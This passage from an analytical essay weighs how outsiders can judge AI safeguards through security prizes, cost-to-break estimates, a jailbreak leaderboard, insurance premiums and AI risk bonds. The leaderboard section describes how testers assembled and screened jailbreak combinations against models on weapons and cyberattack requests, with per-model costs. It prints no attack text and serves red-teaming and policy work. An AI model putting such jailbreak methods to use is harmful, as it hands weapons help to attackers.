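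He proposed judging a system by how much analysis it has had. People trusted the leading ciphers of the 1990s after experts had reviewed them for years or decades. The experts did so because the ciphers were interesting or widely used.

### FEAL, a weak cipher with an unclaimed prize

Schneier's main example was FEAL, a fast cipher designed at the Japanese telephone company NTT. Cryptographers broke it repeatedly and, he wrote, everyone agreed it was badly flawed, yet nobody won the contest to break it.

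Schneier dated the contest to the mid-1980s and recalled that entrants received only encrypted text. *The FEAL-8 Cryptosystem and a Call for Attack* (Miyaguchi, 1990) describes later and somewhat more generous terms. From August 1989 to August 1991, NTT offered one million yen, then roughly $7,000, for breaking a version of the cipher called FEAL-8. Entrants, who paid their own costs, received 1,024 short blocks of text in both original and encrypted form and had to work out the key. Anyone who succeeded then had 500 hours to find five more keys, with the same amount of text for each.

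That was too little text for the attacks researchers were finding. *Celebrating the 25th year of FEAL* (Matsui, 2012) lists an attack from 1990 that needed 10,000 blocks and one from 1991 that needed 2,000. Both also required the attacker to choose which text the cipher encrypted, which the first stage of the contest did not allow. Attacks that worked on ordinary text followed in 1992, but they needed at least 32,768 blocks. These results were good reasons to stop using FEAL-8, but none could have won NTT's prize.

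Matsui, who had helped to find the 1992 attacks, announced a second contest in 2012. It offered only $1,500, but entrants could have up to about a million blocks, and the prize would go to whoever found the key with the fewest. The key was longer than the original's, which ruled out trying every possibility. Matsui reported in *The FEAL Cipher Prize Problem* (2013) that two groups solved it within a year. The winners, Eli Biham and Yaniv Carmeli, used 16,384 blocks. They benefited from two decades of improvements in methods and computers. The second prize was about a fifth the size of the first, so more money cannot explain why someone won it.

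FEAL therefore supports Schneier's complaint about rules more than his complaint about money. Skilled people did attack the cipher, but the prize's payout conditions excluded the attacks they found. NTT seems to have sincerely believed the cipher was secure, since Miyaguchi wrote that it would go on using FEAL-8 "because no successful attack is anticipated". NTT correctly expected that nobody would win the prize, but the cipher was less secure than it believed.

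### How far an unclaimed prize should move an outsider

Schneier concluded that his imaginary burglary contest "proved nothing". Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a more exact answer. Let p be the outsider's initial estimate of the chance that a system is robust, and let q_R and q_F be the claim probabilities of robust and fragile systems. If nobody claims the prize, the estimate becomes:

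p(1 − q_R) / [p(1 − q_R) + (1 − p)(1 − q_F)]

Suppose the outsider starts with a 50% estimate that the system is robust, and the chance of someone claiming the prize is 5% for a robust system and 50% for a fragile one, as in the earlier examples. Out of 100 systems of each kind, the prize would go unclaimed for 95 robust systems and 50 fragile ones. Robust systems account for 95 of these 145 unclaimed prizes, so the outsider's estimate should rise to about 66% if the prize goes unclaimed.

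Suppose that few serious attackers try, and the probability that the prize is claimed falls to 1% for robust systems and 10% for fragile ones. Then the prize goes unclaimed for 99 robust systems and 90 fragile ones, and the estimated chance that a system with an unclaimed prize is robust rises only to about 52%. If being believed is still worth $2 million, the range of stakes that separates the two types also rises, from $4–40 million to $20–200 million.

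| Effort by attackers | Claim probability, robust | Claim probability, fragile | Chance of robustness if unclaimed | Chance of robustness if claimed | Stakes that separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% | $2.2m to $20m |
| Serious | 5% | 50% | 66% | 9% | $4m to $40m |
| Slight | 1% | 10% | 52% | 9% | $20m to $200m |
| Any, under rules that nobody can meet | 0% | 0% | 50% | No claims | None |

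A successful claim is strong evidence that a system is fragile, however hard attackers tried, because a fragile system is always nine or ten times as likely as a robust one to lose the money. How much an unclaimed prize shows depends far more on their effort. It is strong evidence of robustness after an intense attack and almost none after a slight one, but a developer can advertise it in the same words either way.

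Outsiders rarely know which kind of attack took place. Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, returned to this point after a music industry group offered $10,000 to anyone who could strip its copy protection from sample songs. Researchers claimed to have defeated four of the group's technologies, but the group admitted that only two had been broken. Schneier asked why anyone should trust the others even if the group was right, since perhaps nobody skilled had tried to break them.

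When a prize goes unclaimed, an outsider who thought serious and slight effort equally likely should raise the estimated chance that the safeguards are robust from 50% to only 58%. The estimated chance that few people tried should also rise, from 50% to 57%, since a lack of attackers could explain the lack of a winner.

Seven years of slight effort without a claim would bring the estimate to 66%, the same as one year of serious effort, but only if new people try new ideas each year. If the same few people try the same methods every year, the later years add almost no evidence, which is a version of Schneier's complaint about uncontrolled analysis.

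### Telegram, qmail and Oasis

Three cash challenges show how these problems arise in practice.

The messaging app Telegram announced a $200,000 prize in December 2013, after the security expert Geoffroy Couprie criticised its encryption. Telegram's founders, Pavel and Nikolai Durov, called his review flawed. CoinDesk (2013) observed that Couprie would be vindicated if he or a supporter won, and that the Durovs would have a "PR coup" if nobody did.

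According to Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, entrants had about two and a half months to find a secret email address in one user's intercepted messages. They received the app's source code, a detailed description of the encryption and a live record of the traffic, far more than Jaws Technologies had provided. Telegram made the fairly modest claim that a contest without a winner would be "indirect evidence" that its traffic was hard to decrypt.

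Within days, a user of a Russian technology site found a serious flaw that could not win the prize. Telegram fixed it and awarded the finder $100,000 outside the contest. Telegram's *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013) says the flaw would have mattered only if someone hostile had taken over Telegram's server, and that this had never happened. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda was harsher in *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug I’ve Ever Seen*, calling the original version "completely broken". The flaw let whoever controlled the server read "secret chats", which are meant to keep messages from the server, without the users being able to tell. An outsider who knew only that the $200,000 was unclaimed would not have known about the flaw.

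In late 2014 Telegram offered $300,000 under wider rules that let entrants act as the server. Again nobody won, and Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015) reports that the company then released the key so that people could check the task was solvable. The second result is better evidence than the first, because the rules now covered the kind of attack that had embarrassed the company. But the contest still tested only whether entrants could read messages. In the spring of 2015 Jakobsen and Orlandi, in *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto*, found that Telegram's encryption failed a standard definition of security. They saw no way to use this flaw to recover messages, so their result would not have won either contest, but they also saw no reason to settle for a weaker scheme. Telegram later revised its encryption, and *Four Attacks and a Proof for Telegram* (2023) reports both a security proof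 for a slightly altered version and attacks on the version in use.

The prize for the mail program qmail was much smaller and stayed open much longer. In *The qmail security guarantee*, Daniel Bernstein, who wrote qmail, offered $500 in March 1997 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole, such as a way to take over another user's account. He excluded attacks that only knock a server offline, and problems in the operating system or other software around qmail. A group of users offered another $1,000 for a year under similar rules. Nobody claimed the group's prize, and the money went to charity. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) wrote that nobody had found a security hole, and he doubled his own offer to $1,000.

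By Schneier's calculation, the original $500 prize paid for four hours of work, so it added very little to the evidence that qmail was secure. That evidence came from qmail's wide use, because more than a million mail servers ran it and attackers had their own reasons to look for holes. A rival program, Sendmail, had fourteen announced security holes in 1996 and 1997 alone.

In 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski reported flaws that he said would let an attacker take over part of qmail remotely. Bernstein denied the claim, saying that nobody gives that part of the program enough memory for the attack to work. In *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020), Qualys reported that one of the flaws also affected a different part, which had no memory limit in any of the ready-made packages the company examined. Its researchers used the flaw to run commands as almost any user on a standard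 installation.

Bernstein still did not pay. He replied that he ran every part of qmail under a memory limit and recommended that others do the same. Qualys told Guninski that Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts, which put the problem outside the guarantee. In *Short notes on qmail security guarantee* (2020), Guninski objected that qmail's installation instructions do not mention memory limits. Whoever was right, "unclaimed since 1997" now meant that Bernstein had rejected every claim, including one for a flaw that could be exploited on ordinary installations. Yet many people still regarded qmail as among the most secure software available, according to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020).

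The blockchain project Oasis designed a challenge in which nobody could reject a claim. It locked one bitcoin, worth roughly $100,000 in late 2025, behind a key held in secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor that is supposed to keep secrets even from the machine's operator. Anyone who extracted the key before the end of 2025 could take the money. Researchers had recently broken similar hardware on other networks, and Oasis said it was showing confidence "through action". Nobody seems to have reported taking the bitcoin, and Oasis does not appear to have published a result.

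If the bitcoin did survive, the hardware may not be the reason. Oasis kept its usual defences running, including limits on who could operate the machines, and these may have kept hardware specialists away from the processors. The challenge was still a fair test of the network as a whole, since thieves would face the same limits, but it was a weaker test of the hardware. As in Schneier's burglary contest, an attacker who expected to steal more later also had a reason to leave the bitcoin alone, because taking it would reveal that the hardware had failed.

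### Contests that Schneier accepts

Schneier approved of some contests, including the RSA challenges, which offered prizes for factoring large numbers and for finding keys by brute force. Researchers were already interested in both problems, so the prizes drew attention to work they would have done anyway. He also approved of the contest for Twofish, a cipher he had helped design as a candidate for a new US encryption standard. The contest offered $10,000 for the best criticism by anyone other than the designers. The design was public and free to use, and the rules did not define what counted as a break. Schneier on Security's *$10,000 Twofish Cryptanalysis Contest* names Fauzan Mirza and Sean Murphy as the winners, for a paper on how the cipher handles its keys.

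Those rules would have fixed the worst problem with NTT's contest, because a researcher who showed that FEAL-8 was weak could have won without finding the key. But the Twofish prize is not a stake in the sense used here. The designers expected to pay the best entrant whether the cipher was robust or fragile, so the probability of a claim was close to 100% either way, and neither the offer nor the payment was evidence of Twofish's strength. Outsiders learned about its strength from the winning paper and from the fact that nobody submitted a more damaging attack.

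AI developers could copy the open-ended criteria, for example by paying for jailbreaks that work on only some harmful requests. Full disclosure would be harder, because it would also help attackers.

Schneier's objections apply less to the evidence from a developer's decision to post a prize. Suppose a developer stakes $25 million, and being believed is worth $2 million. If everyone expects attackers to make only a slight effort, a developer with a fragile system would lose $2.5 million on average and so does not post, while one with a robust system would lose $250,000 on average and does. In the model, posting identifies the robust system, even though an unclaimed prize would by itself raise an outsider's estimate that the system is robust only from 50% to 52%. The same stake also separates the two types if everyone expects serious effort, so outsiders do not need to know which level of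 effort to expect.

A prize this large would probably attract more attackers, since it would pay for 200,000 hours at Schneier's rate, or about a hundred years of one person's work. That answers his complaint about small prizes. But if the extra effort raised the chance of a successful claim to 10% even for a robust system, its developer would also expect to lose $2.5 million, and nobody would post the prize.

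The prizes companies have offered are far smaller. Telegram offered $200,000 when it was a new app under public criticism, and good publicity could well have been worth more than that to it. If so, it had reason to offer the prize even if it expected someone to win.

Unfair rules undermine posting as thoroughly as they undermine survival, because a fragile developer can safely stake money on a trigger like NTT's.

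## The view that the price of breaking a system is the better measure

On this view, outsiders should ask how much an attacker would have to spend to break the system, whatever the developer is willing to bet. They can investigate this cost without the developer's help, and it doesn't depend on what the developer hopes to gain or how it words the trigger, both of which affect its decision to post a stake.

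The idea comes from ordinary software. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined the cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find a flaw in a system and exploit it. Customers willingly bought firewalls, whose benefit they understood, but they could not tell which of two complex products was more secure. Vendors copied each other's security features and all claimed to be the best. Knowing the cost to break would let customers compare products and judge whether one was secure enough. Schechter noted that a thief has no reason to spend $1,000 breaking into something that holds $100, unless the same method can be reused ten times or more. Universal jailbreaks can be reused, so for them this exception may be the normal case.

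### Finding the price with rewards

Schechter proposed that companies discover the price by offering rewards for flaws. To show that a rival's product is easy to break, a company offers money for a flaw in it, which it can do without the rival's agreement. If someone sells one for $100, a criminal could have bought it for $100 too, so the rival's product costs at most $100 to break. To show that its own product is hard to break, the company pays for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. If it offers $250 and nobody comes forward, presumably nobody can find a flaw for less than $250. The company has shown that its product is more secure than its rival's, at least until the rival repairs the flaw.

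A single sale establishes the upper bound. The lower bound is less reliable, because an unclaimed reward has the weaknesses that Schneier found in unclaimed prizes. Suppose a company offers $100,000, but a researcher who finds a flaw has an even chance of being paid and must spend $10,000 worth of time and legal advice to report it. The researcher will search only if finding a flaw costs less than $40,000. If nobody claims the reward, it supports a lower bound of only $40,000.

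Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treated the scheme as an auction in which many testers compete to sell flaws to one buyer. Schechter had suggested that the reward should rise until someone claims it and then start again from the bottom. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for more money, but someone else may report the same flaw first. In Ozment's example the reward starts at $100 and stands at $436 after two weeks without a report. (The text has it rising by a dollar a day, but the sums use a dollar an hour.)

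Ozment's refinements were mostly meant to attract testers and prevent cheating. Learning a product takes time, so the company should offer high rewards early and commit to a minimum period or a minimum total payout. A trusted third party should check reports and hold the money, because the company might otherwise deny that a flaw was new. Testers can also cheat by reporting a flaw and then selling it to criminals, who can use it until the company repairs it. Ozment therefore suggested withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the repair.

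Other problems had no good solution. A company that guarantees a $20,000 reward must pay it for every new flaw. Reports tend to surge after release, when customers use the product in ways its testers did not foresee. Each repair also reveals that the product had a flaw, so a company that searches hard for flaws may look less secure than one that doesn't. Ozment accepted that the reward would almost certainly be smaller than the total value of what a popular product protects, and thought the reward was more useful for comparing products.

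Rewards are only one way to put a price on insecurity. Böhme (2006), in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, warned that people used "vulnerability markets" for very different arrangements, including rewards, brokers who share flaws among members, insurance, and contracts that pay out if a given security failure occurs. The price of such a contract reflects traders' estimate of the chance of a failure, so it resembles the claim probability in the signalling models more than the cost to break. Böhme's talk *Vulnerability markets* had described the trade in flaws as "neither structured nor liquid", which meant there was no going rate. The price one kind of buyer pays is also a poor guide to what another would pay, because they buy different things. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, bounty programs buy flaws, brokers buy proven ways of exploiting them,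 and governments buy complete attacks.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI measured the price of breaking models without a market, by attacking them itself and adding up the cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which the nonprofit ran in the week of July 13, 2026 on four developers' flagship models, under identical conditions apart from minor settings. The testers started with 67 jailbreak components, most of them adapted from public sources. They assembled 1,000 combinations of these at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500. They tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks. This took several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

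Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per domain. If a combination worked at least half the time, the team retested it on 24 other requests. The team then ran only the combinations that passed the retest on all 72, where they had to meet the three-quarters threshold to count as universal jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost everything. Given ten tries at each of the 360 requests, Grok 4.5 helped with 15, the most of any model.

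| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

The $58 is the average amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 for each universal jailbreak that worked in at least one domain. For cyberattacks alone, the average was $24. FAR.AI's announcement describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 by either method.

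Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks for the other two models.

### How to read the dollar figures

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it works consistently. This attacker screens candidates cheaply and tests the promising ones about a hundred times. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, because ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. By this method, a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206 instead of $24, or $954 without the cheap screening. Cyber goes from being Grok's cheapest domain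 by the simple average to the most expensive of the four in which the model broke. But the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

FAR.AI had to estimate the $14,000 for the two strongest models differently, because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost it could measure. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations would. An attacker choosing at random would then need more than 330 tries on average, and the $14,000 is the estimated cost of that search. The figure therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 combinations without success, it would have been roughly ten times higher. The figure is also an average, and if 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about one attacker in ten would find one within 35 tries.

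FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor and does not certify any model as secure. Its tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and these attacks can be more powerful. Its automated graders also missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, while counting only 2% of the failed attempts as successes. Both suggest that the true cost to break a model is lower than the published one.

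Other omissions make the published cost too low. It covers only the fees for using the model and assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. At the $125 an hour that Schneier allowed for a cryptanalyst, $58 pays for less than half an hour's work. FAR.AI also did not check whether the models' harmful answers were accurate, so an attacker might pay for a jailbreak and get wrong answers. For these reasons, FAR.AI says its figures are not market prices.

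The results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI promised to add new models as they appeared, but developers have since replaced some of the four it tested in July. *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security company F5, matched FAR.AI's results at the time, with Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now ranks a newer version, Grok 4.7 High, third. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers two newer models, tested in November 2026, but it reports the chance that a single attempt gets help with a weapon, not a cost. For chemical weapons this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts for the first model and 18 for the second to get one harmful answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak would provide.

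### How much defence is enough

Schechter's comparison of a $1,000 break-in with a $100 theft leaves out time. A developer can find the flaw before the attacker does, or repair it soon after the attack begins. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, include both possibilities. In their model the developer first commits to a level of testing and a speed of repair. The attacker observes these and decides how much to spend searching for a flaw. Attacking does not pay when

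m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Here m is the rate at which the developer finds flaws, μ is the rate at which it repairs them after an attack, and v is the attacker's gain for each day the jailbreak works. Each unit of effort costs the attacker c and adds r to the speed of the search.

Suppose $10,000 buys a search that would find a flaw in ten days on average, and a working jailbreak is worth $1,000 a day. The developer also takes ten days on average to find the flaw, and another ten to repair it if the attacker finds it first. An attacker who spends the $10,000 has an even chance of finding the flaw first, which would bring in $10,000, so the attack loses $5,000 on average. Smaller and larger searches lose money too. If repairs take 40 days instead, finding the flaw first is worth $40,000, and the same search makes an average profit of $10,000. The search costs the same in both cases, so an outsider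 who knew only that cost could not tell whether the safeguards were enough. To deter the attacker without speeding up repairs, the developer would have to find flaws in two and a half days on average.

Deterring every attack may not be worth the developer's money. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative cases, the developer pays for more testing and faster repair, yet attackers still succeed a third of the time, because stopping them would cost the developer more than it would save. The calculation counts only the developer's own losses, so the developer will stop spending sooner if other people bear most of the harm. The model shows what an outsider needs to know, but its numbers are made up for illustration and don't provide that information for any real system.

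The paper also bears on Schechter's lower bound, which requires the developer to keep repairing flaws until the reports stop. The developer will eventually block every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, testing can reach all of them, and every repair works and lasts. AI systems may not meet these conditions. A paraphrase of a blocked prompt can still work, later training can undo an earlier repair, and longer conversations make new attacks possible. If the set of attacks keeps growing, the developer may eventually block each one and still have some unblocked at any given time. Majumdar and Chavan therefore recommend retesting old attacks after every update, along with harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of attacks.

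### Comparing a tested price with a stake

Testers can measure the price of breaking a system without its developer's cooperation. FAR.AI could test Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even though neither model's developer accepted jailbreaks through a disclosure program. This matters because an attacker can try another model if the first one refuses. A government could not learn from a stake on the strongest model how cheaply someone could get the same help from the weakest.

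A stake, however, can reflect what only the developer knows. Suppose the developer's own testers have found a jailbreak that FAR.AI's toolkit does not include. FAR.AI would get the same result whether or not that jailbreak existed, but the developer would know it might lose a large stake and could decline to post one. Developers can also prepare for a known test. FAR.AI shared its full findings with developers so that they could improve their safeguards, and a developer that blocked only those attacks would get a better result while remaining vulnerable to others. A stake with a broad trigger is harder to prepare for, because attackers choose the method.

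The cost to break a system also affects which stakes can separate robust systems from fragile ones. The earlier examples held the claim probability fixed, but people have more reason to attack when the stake is worth more than the attack costs. In the extreme case, they always attack and succeed when the stake exceeds the cost to break, and otherwise never try. The developer of a fragile system that costs $300 to break would then lose any larger stake, but will still post up to $2 million if being believed is worth that much. Only a stake above $2 million excludes this developer, and the robust developer will lose that stake too if it exceeds the robust system's cost to break. A stake can therefore separate the two only if the robust system costs more than $2 million to break. FAR.AI's tests don't establish whether any model does.

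## The view that an outside party must hold and price the risk

FAR.AI loses no money if it misjudges what a model costs to break. A developer that posts a stake can lose money, but it also profits from being believed, and outsiders can only guess by how much. An insurer or investor could avoid both problems, because it loses money if it judges badly and, since it doesn't sell the system, has less reason to overrate it. It can also inspect the system before committing money and compare it with rival systems. Outsiders would learn about the safeguards mainly from the price the insurer or investor charged for taking the risk, or from its refusal to take it.

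*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for insurers. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK already offer to check AI systems, but few if any have official accreditation, and they lose little money if their verdicts are wrong. An insurer that approves a dangerous system, by contrast, has to pay the resulting claims. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the report, sells insurance and certification for AI agents, so it stands to profit if readers agree. The co-authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

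### What a premium can reveal

Suppose an insurer charges a developer $800,000 for a policy that pays $10 million if someone defeats its safeguards within a year. Unless the insurer expects to lose money on the policy, it must put the chance of a payout at 8% or less. If it charges a second developer $5 million for the same policy, it presumably thinks the second system is much easier to break. An outsider can infer this from the premium and the payout, without guessing how much the developer gains from being believed.

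Real premiums are harder to interpret because they depend on more than the safeguards. In the formula Trout and colleagues propose, the insurer multiplies the cost of a typical incident by its probability and by how heavily the customer uses AI. It then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers will claim at once, and adds a profit margin. An agent that trades shares for a brokerage would therefore cost more to insure than one that summarises documents for a law firm, even if both used the same model and the same filters.

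A discount for better safeguards would be more informative than the total premium, since it reflects the safeguards alone. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to do the same, using attacks by hired testers to estimate how bad a failure could be and ordinary performance tests to estimate how often failures occur.

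An insurer that cannot price two systems differently can still require each to meet certain conditions before covering it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of cyber insurers requiring multi-factor authentication. A policy then shows that a company met the insurer's conditions, but not how far it exceeded them.

None of this helps the public unless someone publishes the terms. CSIS cites a press report that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, but the report relied on people familiar with the policy, and readers can infer almost nothing about safeguards from a limit without a premium. Trout and colleagues want insurers to report the number of AI policies they sell, the premiums they collect and the share they pay out in claims. Those totals would show how the market was doing without revealing the price of covering any one developer.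 *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) also predicts that insurance pricing will help outsiders understand the risks of AI development, but says a robust market still needs legal, regulatory and scientific advances.

### AI risk bonds

Investors could take the risk instead of insurers. Under one proposal, a developer would sell "AI risk bonds", which resemble the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. The process would have four steps:

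1. The developer chooses the failure that the bond will cover and writes the trigger into the terms before the sale.
2. An accredited auditor examines the developer's risk management and the wording of the trigger, and gives the bond a rating.
3. Investors buy the bond, and their money, called the principal, goes into escrow.
4. If the failure happens, some or all of the principal goes to the people it harmed. Otherwise the investors get their principal back, with a higher return than a safe investment would have paid.

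The proposal lets developers write their own triggers because neither they nor a regulator can list in advance every way an AI system might misbehave. Its examples are systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions or persistently make false statements, but a developer could also write a trigger for universal jailbreaks.

The return that investors demand, known as the yield, depends on how likely they think they are to lose the principal. Suppose a safe investment turns $1 into $1.04 over the bond's term, and the chance of losing everything is q. An investor who cares only about the average outcome will buy the bond if it promises to turn $1 into at least

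1.04 / (1 − q)

For a robust system with a 5% chance of failure, a risk-neutral investor would require a promised repayment of about $1.09 per dollar invested, a yield of 9.5%. For a fragile system with a 50% chance, the repayment would be $2.08, a yield of 108%, which few developers would pay. The investors in the proposal's model are risk-averse, so they demand more, and above a certain chance of failure no yield would persuade them to invest.

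In the model, investors accept a lower yield if they expect the system to behave better on average. They also accept a lower yield if they are less uncertain about its behaviour, provided they expect it to stay clear of the trigger. The proposal concludes that developers would gain by disclosing more. That holds when disclosure only reduces uncertainty, but a developer that disclosed a serious weakness would also lower investors' expectations and might have to pay a higher yield.

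The proposal also expects investors to demand a higher yield when a trigger is badly written. This is plausible for a vague trigger, because investors cannot tell when they would lose their money, but wrong for a narrow one. Investors lose only if the trigger is met, so a trigger that excludes the likely failures makes the bond safer for them. In the proposal's own model, the yield falls when only a more extreme outcome would meet the trigger. A developer whose bond excluded universal jailbreaks might therefore pay 5%, while a rival with equally good safeguards, whose bond covered those jailbreaks, paid 9.5%. Auditors could give the narrow bond a poor rating, but its buyers would have little reason to care. Yields are therefore comparable only between bonds with nearly the same trigger.

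### Whose money is at risk

When a risk bond's trigger is met, the investors lose their principal. The developer owes them a return only if the failure does not happen, so it has bought protection against a failure instead of staking money on avoiding one. The bond gives the developer a reason to improve its safeguards only if doing so lowers the price it pays.

Suppose a failure would cost $10 million, and a developer can reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 5% by repairing its safeguards. If it has staked its own $10 million, the repair saves it $4.5 million on average, even if nobody else knows about the repair. If investors or an insurer will bear the whole loss at a price already fixed, the repair saves it nothing. The developer then gains only if they notice the repair and charge less next time.

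Insurance can also leave part of the loss with the customer, usually through a deductible, which the customer must pay before the insurer pays anything. If the developer has to pay the first $2 million, the repair saves the developer $900,000 even if the insurer never notices it. The table assumes that investors and insurers charge exactly the average loss they expect.

| Arrangement | Who loses the $10 million | Developer's saving if nobody notices the repair | Developer's saving if the price reflects the repair |
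|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own stake | The developer | $4.5m | $4.5m (there is no price to change) |
| Risk bond, or insurance without a deductible | Investors or the insurer | Nothing | $4.5m |
| Insurance with a $2m deductible | The developer loses $2m and the insurer $8m | $0.9m | $4.5m |

A deductible works like a stake inside an insurance policy, and it can separate robust systems from fragile ones in the same way. Raising it by $1 million costs a developer $50,000 on average if its system has a 5% chance of failure, and $500,000 if the chance is 50%. If the insurer offers $200,000 off the premium in return, only the developer of the robust system gains by accepting. An outsider who knew which deductible each developer chose could learn something about how robust their systems were, even if the insurer could not tell the systems apart.

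The catastrophe bonds AI Frontiers describes would cover rarer and larger disasters than risk bonds would. A better safety rating would lower the developer's yearly payments and a worse one would raise them, so the developer would have a continuing reason to maintain its safeguards, but only against weaknesses the raters could detect.

AI Frontiers estimates that five leading developers might each pay about $10 million a year, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. It assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and that they demand a yield that covers this loss plus a premium of four to six times the loss for taking on a poorly understood risk. This makes the yield a poor guide to the chance of a disaster. A 12% yield could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want a 10% premium, or that they expect to lose 4% and want an 8% premium.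 In the second case the premium is only twice the expected loss, which is within the range for past catastrophe bonds.

Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, but an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall just as bondholders lost their principal, so part of the yield would also compensate investors for the risk of losing money on both at once. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset this risk by betting against technology shares. It also argues that a failure to sell the bonds would be a warning that the risk of a disaster is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally stay away because they did not understand the trigger.

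Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds can replace insurers. Investors must put up the full possible payout in advance, which makes this kind of cover expensive, and catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors also know much less than developers do, so someone would still have to inspect the systems first. AIUC sells that kind of inspection, but the risk-bond proposal also relies on auditors to inform investors.

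### What insurers cover in 2026

The oldest AI insurance product on the market is a performance guarantee. CSIS reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered one called aiSure since 2018. The customer and the insurer agree on an accuracy or error rate for an AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations, backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI. In November, Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) announced a policy for smaller American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf.

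Advertised cover can be broader than actual cover. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that only $500,000 of a company's $5 million cyber insurance may apply to AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and counts a threat as covered if an insurer's public description names it. The paper acknowledges that far fewer would count if it had required evidence from the contracts.

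Little of this insurance concerns jailbreaks of a leading developer's model. Most buyers are businesses that use AI or build products on someone else's model, and the typical insured failure is a wrong answer or a botched task. Criminal misuse is the main reason to worry about jailbreaks, and Trout and colleagues write that insurers will always struggle to control or price it. The price of an aiSure policy might show that a mortgage-screening tool is accurate, but not how well its safeguards resist attack.

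Ordinary business insurance is starting to exclude AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, made three exclusions available for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and the other two are narrower. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed by April to use these or similar exclusions. By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states. According to CSIS, regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, though AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

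Many customers may not have noticed. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports the view of Erin Kenneally that most companies have not bought AI insurance and many have lost the AI cover they had. (Kenneally's company sells evidence that would help insurers price AI risks.)

An insurer's refusal to cover one developer would be a warning about that developer if the insurer covered its rivals. The standard exclusions are a form of pooling because they apply to generative AI in general, whether the system is robust or fragile. They show that insurers doubt their own ability to judge AI risks, but they don't show which developer has the better safeguards. Older policies that never mention AI are no more informative. Trout and colleagues estimate that such policies contained more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, and nobody had priced that risk.

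### A promise that every developer makes

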